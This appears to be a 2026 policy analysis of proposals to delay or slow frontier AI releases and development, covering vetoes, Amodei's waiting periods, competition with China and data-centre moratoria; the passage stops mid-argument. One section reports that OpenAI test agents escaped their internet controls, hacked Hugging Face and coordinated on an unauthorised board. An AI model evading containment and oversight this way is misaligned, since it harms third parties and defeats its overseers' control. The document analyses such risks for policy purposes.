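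### The delay of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to offer the model only to approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI began the limited preview with 20 partners on 26 June, according to Quartz (2026). Altman told employees that officials were approving access one customer at a time.

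The request had no basis in a published order or statute. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed because this looked like the quickest way to a wide release, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

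Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the outcome as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The executive order of 2 June supports the official's claim as a statement of law, but the claim is hard to accept as an account of OpenAI's position. Two weeks before the preview, the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt that it could refuse a request.

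The episodes are evidence for a formal power to block releases, though they don't clearly favor any one plan. Officials who had promised not to license models ended up doing something very close to it, because they thought the danger was real and had no other tool. Commerce stopped Fable three days after launch, a speed that a statutory regulator without emergency powers could hardly have matched. But neither company had a published standard to meet, and Commerce restricted Anthropic's models while leaving others alone that, on Anthropic's evidence, could do the same thing. Rozenshtein adds that the order could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

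Fable had also gone through extensive outside testing, in which the government took part. The dispute was about how serious one newly found flaw was, and there was no agreed way to measure that. A standards body that tested models before release would not by itself have prevented the dispute. Anthropic has since proposed to score a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic presents the scale as a starting point for talks with governments. A regulator could use a similar scale to decide whether a flaw calls for a repair or a recall, but it shouldn't leave the scoring to the companies.

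### The cost of each mistake

A regulator with a veto can mistakenly block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Blocking a safe model deprives the developer of revenue, customers of a useful product, and security teams of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Members of the public may die if the regulator approves a dangerous model.

Let *C* be the cost of blocking a safe model, *L* the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. On average, blocking costs (1 − *p*)*C* and releasing costs *pL*. The regulator should therefore block when

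*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as mistakenly blocking a safe one, the regulator should block any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, even one that is 98% likely to be safe.

Suppose a regulator tests 500 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Its test fails 9 of the dangerous models and 49 of the 490 safe ones, so only 9 of the 58 models that fail are dangerous. If *L* is 99 times *C*, blocking all 58 prevents harm worth 891*C* and costs 49*C*, so the public is much better off even though most of the blocks were mistakes. If *L* is only 4 times *C*, the same policy prevents harm worth 36*C* and still costs 49*C*, so the public would be better off without it. This is a good argument for limiting the veto to catastrophic risks, as Amodei proposes, because a fallible veto makes sense for harms as large as an engineered pandemic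 but very little sense for harms as small as rude answers.

*L* should include only the harm that the release adds. If eight other models can already write the same exploit, withdrawing Fable for that reason prevents almost no harm. Withdrawing it would prevent more if the same trick unlocks abilities that no other model has, which is what the government seems to have feared. A regulator therefore has to compare each model with those already available rather than rely on test results for that model alone.

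Refusal is also rarely final. The developer of a blocked Heron would repair the safeguards and reapply, so a mistaken block would usually delay release by a few weeks. A second test that was as accurate as the first and made its errors independently would clear about 44 of the 49 safe models that had failed, and about one of the 9 dangerous ones. Real tests make some of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller, but a short delay is still often better than an immediate yes or no.

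Neither a developer nor a regulator fairly weighs the harm of releasing a dangerous model against the harm of delaying a useful one. A developer loses sales during a delay but would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe, so it will tend to release too early. Officials get the blame if they approve a model that kills people, while few voters notice when a useful product arrives late, so officials will tend to delay too long. Economists have long made this complaint about the approval of medicines. A veto corrects the developer's bias toward early release, and deadlines and appeals are meant to correct the regulator's bias toward delay.

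### Burden of proof, deadlines and appeals

An aircraft maker has to show that its design meets the rules, but a developer can't show in the same way that nobody will ever get round Heron's refusals. Anthropic argued in June that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, new releases would stop across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the limits of testing support it. A developer can still prove that it ran the required tests, gave an evaluator enough time and access, and kept the measured failure rate below a stated limit.

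Anthropic roughly divides the burden of proof between the developer and the agency. A missing report or a rushed evaluation is a violation in itself, so the developer has to show that it did the required work. To act on the danger a model poses, however, the agency must find that a significant risk of catastrophe remains.

The division matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the evaluator has had plenty of time to test Heron and reports that it can't tell whether the maintenance trick would help a real attacker much. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's framework, Heron goes on sale because nobody has found a significant risk. In the mandatory stage of Hassabis's proposal, Heron stays off the market because it has not passed. OpenAI would let the company decide but require it to publish the evaluator's doubts.

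A deadline determines what happens when the reviewer is slow. Its length was already in dispute in May, when one draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days and some companies wanted about 14 (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*). The final limit of 30 days is enough time to run an existing cyber exercise but not to build a new one, so the regulator must have its tests ready before it receives the model.

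OpenAI's default allows the developer to release once time runs out, which would reward a developer for handing over information slowly. Congress could prevent this by starting the clock only when testers have full access, and by stopping it if they find a specific danger that the developer has not fixed.

| Plan or action | Strongest power | If the reviewer does nothing | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
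| Anthropic's framework | Refusal and recall | The model can go on sale | None for routine review; a temporary order could lapse unless a court upholds it | Fast-track court review, offered as an option |
| Hassabis, mandatory stage | Refusal | The model apparently stays off the US market | Up to 30 days in the voluntary stage; none stated for this one | None described |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Recommendation, after a compulsory wait | The model can go on sale after the deadline | Congress would set it | None described; CAISI would have no veto |
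| Commerce's order of June 2026 | Recall | The model stays offline | None | A lawsuit |

An appeal has to be quick to be useful, because a model may be obsolete by the time its developer wins a judgment a year later. Legion LegalTech's suit was a week old when Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic's proposal is the most developed on appeals. Under it, the agency would hold all models of equal ability to the same standard, and a developer could challenge a remedy before a judge in an expedited process. Hassabis could borrow FINRA's appeal process, but he hasn't said he would. Since most disputes would be about test results, a retest by a second group of experts might settle many of them faster than a judge could.

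Appeals also need a public standard, or at least one the company can see. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The test questions should stay secret, but the passing level and the appeals procedure are much less sensitive.

### Internal models and published weights

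The power to block a release doesn't reduce the risk from models that a company keeps to itself, like the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face. If the regulator blocks Heron's release, the company's staff can still use it to design its successor, and a spy can still steal it. Strict limits on release might increase the risk from internal use, because a company that can't sell its best model has more computing power free to run it internally.

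OpenAI's periodic assessments of internal models would inform officials but give them no power to stop anything. Anthropic's framework would let the agency restrict "already-deployed models", but elsewhere it refers to models that a developer "deploys internally", so a court could read the power as either covering or excluding internal models. The company's later draft bill is clearer because it provides for court orders against dangerous internal use. Officials would need a further power to halt the training of a new model.

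Recall works well on a hosted model because every request passes through the developer's machines. Anthropic cut off Fable worldwide within hours. But customers may suddenly lose a tool they rely on. A regulator could reduce the damage by restricting one dangerous function first, or by keeping access open for hospitals and power grid operators.

TechCentral points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, no authority can recall or pause the model. Even the export rules that Commerce used against Anthropic contain an exception for widely disseminated software, and that exception fits a model that anyone may download much better than it fit Fable.

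The release of open weights cannot be reversed, so a regulator can prevent a mistake only by acting beforehand. A cautious regulator would ask for stronger evidence before publication than before a hosted launch. It could also require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for some months first, so that problems can be found while the developer can still switch it off. Open-weight developers would lose time, and users who want to run a model privately would have to wait, but in most cases the delay would do far less harm than an error nobody can undo.

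The administration appears to have chosen the opposite approach. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), summarising a report by Axios, says the August framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. If that is right, the government does not review open-source models, even though it could not withdraw them after release as it could closed ones.

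## The power to slow development inside AI companies

Both of the developments that led Amodei to call for a slowdown in September 2026 took place inside AI companies, with models that no customer could use, so a review before release would have missed them. His June proposal had focused on releases, but by 30 November he wanted officials to have power over training and internal research too.

### From release to development

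AI has become useful for building AI. Amodei wrote in September that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly for this reason. So far this is a partial form of recursive self-improvement, because people still run the research. In the full form, a model would build a more capable successor without human involvement, and the successor could then do the same. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to in the near future.

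METR's November review, which found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, supports him on the partial form. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. These answers came from informal polls and interviews. If researchers really got 12 times as much useful work done, their models would probably be improving much more than twice as fast. METR also found that people still controlled the process, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

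Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* describes some experimental evidence from a project in which Anthropic's models had to propose and test hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. The project covered only one problem and two people, so it doesn't show when AI could take over the researchers' whole job.

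Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. METR's investigation found that roughly 700 agents, or copies of the models working on their own, attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports.

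Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for its instructions could do far more harm. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for this forecast.

Amodei proposes "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers would have had little to study. Now he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The policy writer Dean Ball signed a July letter in favour of pacing from AI company employees and others. He said that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted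 a temporary slowdown to a rate still "much faster than even today's", according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

In September Amodei proposed measures that relied largely on cooperation. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, frontier developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with China. The companies' White House accord of 29 September was also voluntary. Two months later there was still no new law, and Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as VandeHei and Allen report.

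### Amodei's five principles

The November essay outlines what such a law should contain. It is not a draft bill. A Japanese summary, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), sets out the five principles roughly as follows:

1. Developers would assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
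2. A government agency, or a private organisation that the government has approved, would test the models and audit the companies. Officials could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Developers would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
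5. A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet safety and security standards for that level. If it didn't, officials could stop its training or deployment.

The second and fifth principles would both let officials halt a training run, but on different grounds. Suppose Heron's successor can break into a well-defended network without help. Under the second principle, officials would need evidence that the model posed an unacceptable risk. Under the fifth, the law might already require any model with that ability to be kept on computers that a foreign intelligence service couldn't easily steal it from. Officials could then stop the training because the computers weren't secure enough, however risky they thought the model was. The company would know in advance what it had to do, but someone would first have to write standards for abilities that no model has yet shown.

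### The waiting period

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from speeding up too much. Without the wait, he writes, the "AI automation loop" could accelerate out of control (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). The developer could use the time to study the new model before it influenced the next one. According to NTV's Turkish account, *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), there would be narrow exemptions for safety and alignment testing. The principle does not stop the developer from selling the model during the wait, if it has passed its other tests.

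Suppose Heron's developer finishes a much stronger model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers could use each new model for 106 days before the next one arrived, but with a 90-day wait they would have only 30 days.

The effect on progress is smaller than this suggests, because the researchers can go on using the previous model while they wait. Let *r* be how fast they work with the old model, as a fraction of how fast they would work with the new one. Each day of waiting then costs 1 − *r* days of progress, so a wait of *W* days delays the next model by

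delay = *W* × (1 − *r*)

| Wait | Days of use if the next model arrives on day 120 | Delay if the old model is 75% as useful | Delay if the old model is 20% as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 106 | 3.5 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 60 | 15 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 30 | 22.5 days | 72 days |

These numbers are invented, but others would show the same pattern. When each model is only somewhat better than the last, a 90-day wait delays the next one by only about three weeks. If a new model is five times as useful for research, the delay is more than two months. So the rule slows development most when AI research is speeding up sharply, which is when Amodei wants it to. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a stricter rule and claims the same advantage for it. Under that rule, AI companies could do AI research only with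 models trained at least nine months earlier. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose such a rule, because if they are right, it won't slow development much.

Companies may not keep to a regular 120-day schedule. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. If each counted as significantly stronger than the one before, the next model would have been ready before the 90-day wait on the previous one ended. Researchers would always have been working with an older generation, and the rule would have slowed Anthropic more than the table suggests.

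### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait for new models that advance the frontier. Safety and security research is allowed during the wait if the company judges that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and says the wait may get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He argues, correctly, that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. But two weeks gives outsiders little time to learn anything. METR needed 11 weeks for its study of Anthropic's research, which would fit within a 90-day wait (about 13 weeks).

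The delay to Anthropic's next model is a bigger sacrifice. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January. It is using the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Small-scale research continues. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

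Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software developer scornful of the whole campaign, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The blog accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Disclosure to investors makes the delay more credible, but it doesn't show whether the six weeks made the next model safer.

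OpenAI also paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before a limited launch, and in September its largest planned training run was still on hold while it built new safeguards, according to The Indian Express.

### What would count, and who would check

A waiting period requires a definition of a "significantly" more capable model, and Amodei's outline doesn't include one. If the law compared each model only with the one before it, a company could avoid the wait by improving in small steps. For example, if the threshold were a gain of five points on some capability index, a company could produce four models, each three points better than the one before, without triggering the wait, even though the fourth would be nine points ahead of the first. The law should therefore compare a new model with the strongest one that has already served its waiting period. The third model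 would then have to wait, because it would be six points ahead of the first.

AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and adding private tests that companies can't train for. For this purpose, the score should give a lot of weight to skill at AI research, because a model could be much better than its predecessor at designing training runs even if it is no better at biology or law.

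A waiting period also needs a defined start. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but a reader of AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends. A developer may keep improving a model for months after people start using it, and may have a very capable checkpoint weeks before the final version. If the law covered only finished models, researchers could use the checkpoint to help develop the next model and start the formal waiting period later. A better rule would cover any version that crossed the capability threshold, finished or not, and would start the waiting period only when the developer reported that version to the regulator.

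To check compliance, inspectors would need a record of every job that used the new model inside the company. They would look for code it had written for the next training run, experiments it had designed, and text it had generated as training data. Most of this would leave traces in the company's logs, which embedded evaluators could read if they had full access. They currently have no right to that access, and a company could narrow it just when an audit threatened to delay training, according to another comment on the same blog.

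The safety exemption is harder to police. Suppose Heron's developer asks the new model to build a faster tool for finding errors in training data. The tool would help researchers remove examples of deception, which is safety work, but it would also make the next model more capable. AI Futures Project thinks most research will mix safety and capability work in this way, and that a regulator will struggle to separate them. One of its proposals is to make companies publish the code and results of work they claim is for safety, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, since its competitors would get the results too. But it might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make those experiments less useful. The group would drop the exemption if companies exploited it too easily.

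Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge where safety work ends and capability work begins, but Tech Trenches notes that the essay doesn't say anyone checks Anthropic's 14-day rule or publishes a record of which jobs used the model. Anthropic could fix that now, since METR already has a team inside the company. A short public statement from METR after each wait would make the experiment much more useful to legislators.

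### Limits on capability relative to people

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

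Altman and Brockman's limit goes further in one respect than Amodei's fifth principle, which would let a company build a model of any ability if its safeguards were good enough. They think that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding", so their limit could hold back a model even if its developer had taken every proper precaution.

They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, testers give the model a passage and record the probability, *p*, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

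perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while a better predictor that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and improves smoothly, so it could be a good early warning, but it would be a poor legal limit by itself. The result depends on the passage and on how the model divides text into tokens, so companies would have to use the same secret text and adjust for differences in tokenization. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. There is also no obvious way to use perplexity to compare a model with people, because even quite weak language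 models predict the next word better than people do.

The first threshold would depend on monitorability, or how reliably a developer can tell what its model is doing. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree in advance on how much monitoring had to improve before they crossed each threshold. This is the most practical part of the plan, since OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. A monitoring standard might therefore start to restrain companies soon, long before anyone decides how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

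OpenAI gives no date or threshold figures and names no body to enforce the limits. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has started to publish its own perplexity results, which reveals some information to competitors and gives other companies a scale they can respond to.

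Hassabis has supported a coordinated slowdown in more general terms. In September he wrote that Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through. On 30 November he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. The Standards Body he proposed in July would act only at release, so it would need new powers to slow development.

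### Can companies slow down alone?

Amodei and Altman run two of the companies they want to slow down. According to Freedom Bunker, Sacks said in September that if Amodei really believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the laboratories to police themselves, without asking permission or forming a cartel. On this view, a company that thinks it is moving too fast can stop without a law that makes its rivals stop too.

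The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI show that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June that a pause would hold only if the other leading laboratories joined and there was a credible way to verify that they had. It has since delayed without such a deal. Sacks and Zuckerberg are right that the companies could do more on their own, and a sceptic can fairly ask why Anthropic waits 14 days when Amodei thinks 60 to 90 would be right.

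But the lost time adds up with each new model. If Heron's developer were the only one to adopt a 90-day wait, and its old model was 75% as useful as the new one, it would lose about 22 days with each generation. After four generations it would be three months behind where it would have been, enough to use up a typical American lead. It would lose customers and researchers, and a less careful company would then have the most capable model. OpenAI says its own September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

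Companies could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products could look very much like an agreement of that kind. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution-control equipment, and they settled. AI companies would have a better motive, but they would still have to convince a court that less competition was good for the public. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

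If a law imposes the same wait on every frontier developer, no company falls behind an American rival by obeying, and none has to make a private deal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should also set voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws can take time. Agreeing on how to measure a model's capabilities would be much safer legally than agreeing on when to train the next one.

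### Would China catch up?

A law of this kind would not bind Chinese developers, and many opponents of pacing assume that China would keep going at the same speed until it took the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, found that assumption doubtful in December, because Chinese companies owe much of their speed to American ones.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk then uses work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to ask how large the gap would be if Chinese companies couldn't follow the Americans:

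- The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months.
- Distillation of American models seems to recover about 6.5 months of this for China.
- That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch observes.

Besides using distillation, Chinese companies can follow the leader by waiting for training data to get cheaper, copying methods that have already worked, or stealing secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. If the leader slows down, the follower gets less help and slows down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

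The estimate for distillation is the weakest part of this. It relies on a few experiments, such as those the Chinese company DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and other estimates vary widely. American companies have also begun to hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data available to copiers by 90% to 99%. If these defences hold, China will fall further behind, but it will depend less on American models and will slow down less when American companies do.

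By a rough estimate, a 90-day wait would stretch the illustrative company's 120-day cycle to about 142 days if the old model were 75% as useful as the new one. The company would lose about two months of progress a year. At that rate, an American lead of 6.5 months would last more than three years, even if Chinese companies didn't slow down at all. If the old model were only 20% as useful, the company would lose about four and a half months a year, and the lead would be gone in under 18 months. So the wait would use up the lead fastest when the wait was most needed. An agency with power to extend it would have to watch Chinese progress closely.

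ChinaTalk is more confident about longer delays before public release, because they deprive Chinese companies of new models to copy. But under Amodei's waiting period, Heron could go on sale while its developer was still forbidden to use it for research. A Chinese company could buy access through a reseller and use Heron to develop its own next model from the first day. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk thinks coding is the area where Chinese companies have copied most and are closest to the Americans. A regulator could reduce the problem by withholding Heron's strongest research abilities from the public until the wait was over, but legitimate customers would also have to go without them.

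Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with measures against China. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him calling for controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote use of foreign data centres, better protection for model weights and a crackdown on distillation. He supports three bills before Congress that would tighten the export controls. These measures would help preserve a lead over China during a slowdown, but the objection about China would be much stronger if Congress passed the waiting period without them.

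### Is pacing too weak?

Some critics think Amodei's plan would let AI companies do the most dangerous things after a short delay. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the waiting periods in Amodei's plan "too fast" and said nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

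Yoon is right about the near future, because a three-week delay to each model would hardly be noticeable in an industry whose pace may have doubled in a year. The wait matters more as a limit on self-improvement. If a company needs each new model to build the next, a 90-day wait allows about four rounds a year, however good the models become, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Four rounds could still be too many if each produced a very large jump in ability. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the agency was willing to use its power to extend the wait.

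Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures Project argue that scientists don't know how to determine what a future model will be able to do or how dangerous it will be, so regulators who judge models one at a time will end up giving dangerous work "a stamp of approval". This criticism applies most to Amodei's second and fifth principles, which require someone to decide that a risk is acceptable or a safeguard sufficient. It applies less to the waiting period, because the delay applies whether or not the tests find anything.

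Their organisation's earlier proposal shows how hard it is to say what would be acceptable. Under one of its options, outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and the law would limit that chance to perhaps 1% a month. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months would together create a risk of about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42). The group offers 1% only as an example of what the United States might achieve without losing its lead over China, starting from a 75% risk at full speed. These figures are very uncertain, but anyone who believes them has a strong reason to prefer a ban.

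Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks it can be done safely, or how Anthropic would find out that it couldn't. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. This is a good question because it sets aside competition with China. If Amodei would still say no, his case depends on the benefits of AI and on his confidence in safety methods, and METR found Anthropic's evidence for those methods far from adequate.

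To ban superintelligence, Congress would have to define it, which is at least as hard as defining a significantly stronger model. An American ban also wouldn't stop a Chinese company unless China agreed to one. But a complete halt would be easier to enforce than a waiting period. AI Futures Project suggests that the government could make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, so that inspectors would only have to check that no frontier training was going on. They wouldn't have to decide whether research was for safety or measure how much better a new model was.

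## Whether limits on data centres would govern frontier AI

A data-centre moratorium is a legal halt on building or expanding data centres. Unlike AI Futures Project's complete halt to frontier training, it would let companies run anything on the chips they already had, but would make it hard for them to install more.

Limits on data centres have more popular support in the United States than any other restraint on AI. The economist Noah Smith collects the polls in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, published on Noahpinion. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, while opposition to nuclear power plants peaked at 63% in 2001. In surveys for Heatmap News, support for a data centre nearby fell from 43% to 21% in about a year.

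Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national freeze on building AI data centres. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Whether a construction freeze would pause AI development depends on how much AI progress comes from new hardware.

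### Freezes in New York, Texas and Congress

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a moratorium on large new data centres. Her executive order stops state permits for them for up to a year while regulators write standards for their use of power and water, according to The News Minute's *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow*. Higgins, in *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*, gives the threshold as 50 megawatts. The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is a modest sum in this industry, and New York had not attracted the largest data centres.

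Texas matters much more to AI developers. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the state's main grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped giving sites of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. On 21 September Abbott also halted their environmental permits. Regulators resumed issuing those permits on 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December.

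KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large data centres in Texas could face delays. Many news stories gave a much larger figure, saying that the state had frozen 1,800 projects needing 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record load. That was the whole queue of requests, and the head of the state's utility commission had already said that much of it would never materialise. A better guide to the scale is the sorting by ERCOT, the grid operator, which conditionally placed 204 projects, needing 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and 158, needing 127.9 gigawatts, in the next. Even the top tier needs 35 times the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

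The Texas grid pause doesn't apply to sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, or to sites that generate their own power, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. The halt on environmental permits restricted some sites that generate their own power, because gas generators need air permits. After the halt ended, regulators gave an air permit to a $24 billion data centre planned by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported. The halt could soon return. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, vowed to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

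The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, is far broader. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", plus sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Nobody could build, finish or upgrade one until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release. Congress would also have to ensure that workers share the economic gains, and that new data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies. Local communities would get a veto over new sites.

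The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

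### Effective compute

More hardware is only one way to get a better model. Algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of compute yields, also rises as developers find better methods and better training data. Researchers multiply the two to get effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer's hardware quadruples in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows to 12 times what it was. The developer can then train a model that would have needed 12 times last year's hardware with last year's methods. If a freeze stops the hardware from growing, effective compute still triples.

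Going from 12 to 3 looks like a cut of three quarters, but that overstates the effect. Capability tends to rise by a similar step each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor, so the fair comparison is between logarithms:

ln 3 ÷ ln 12 = 0.44

Progress would continue at 44% of its former rate, and an advance that used to take a year would take about 27 months.

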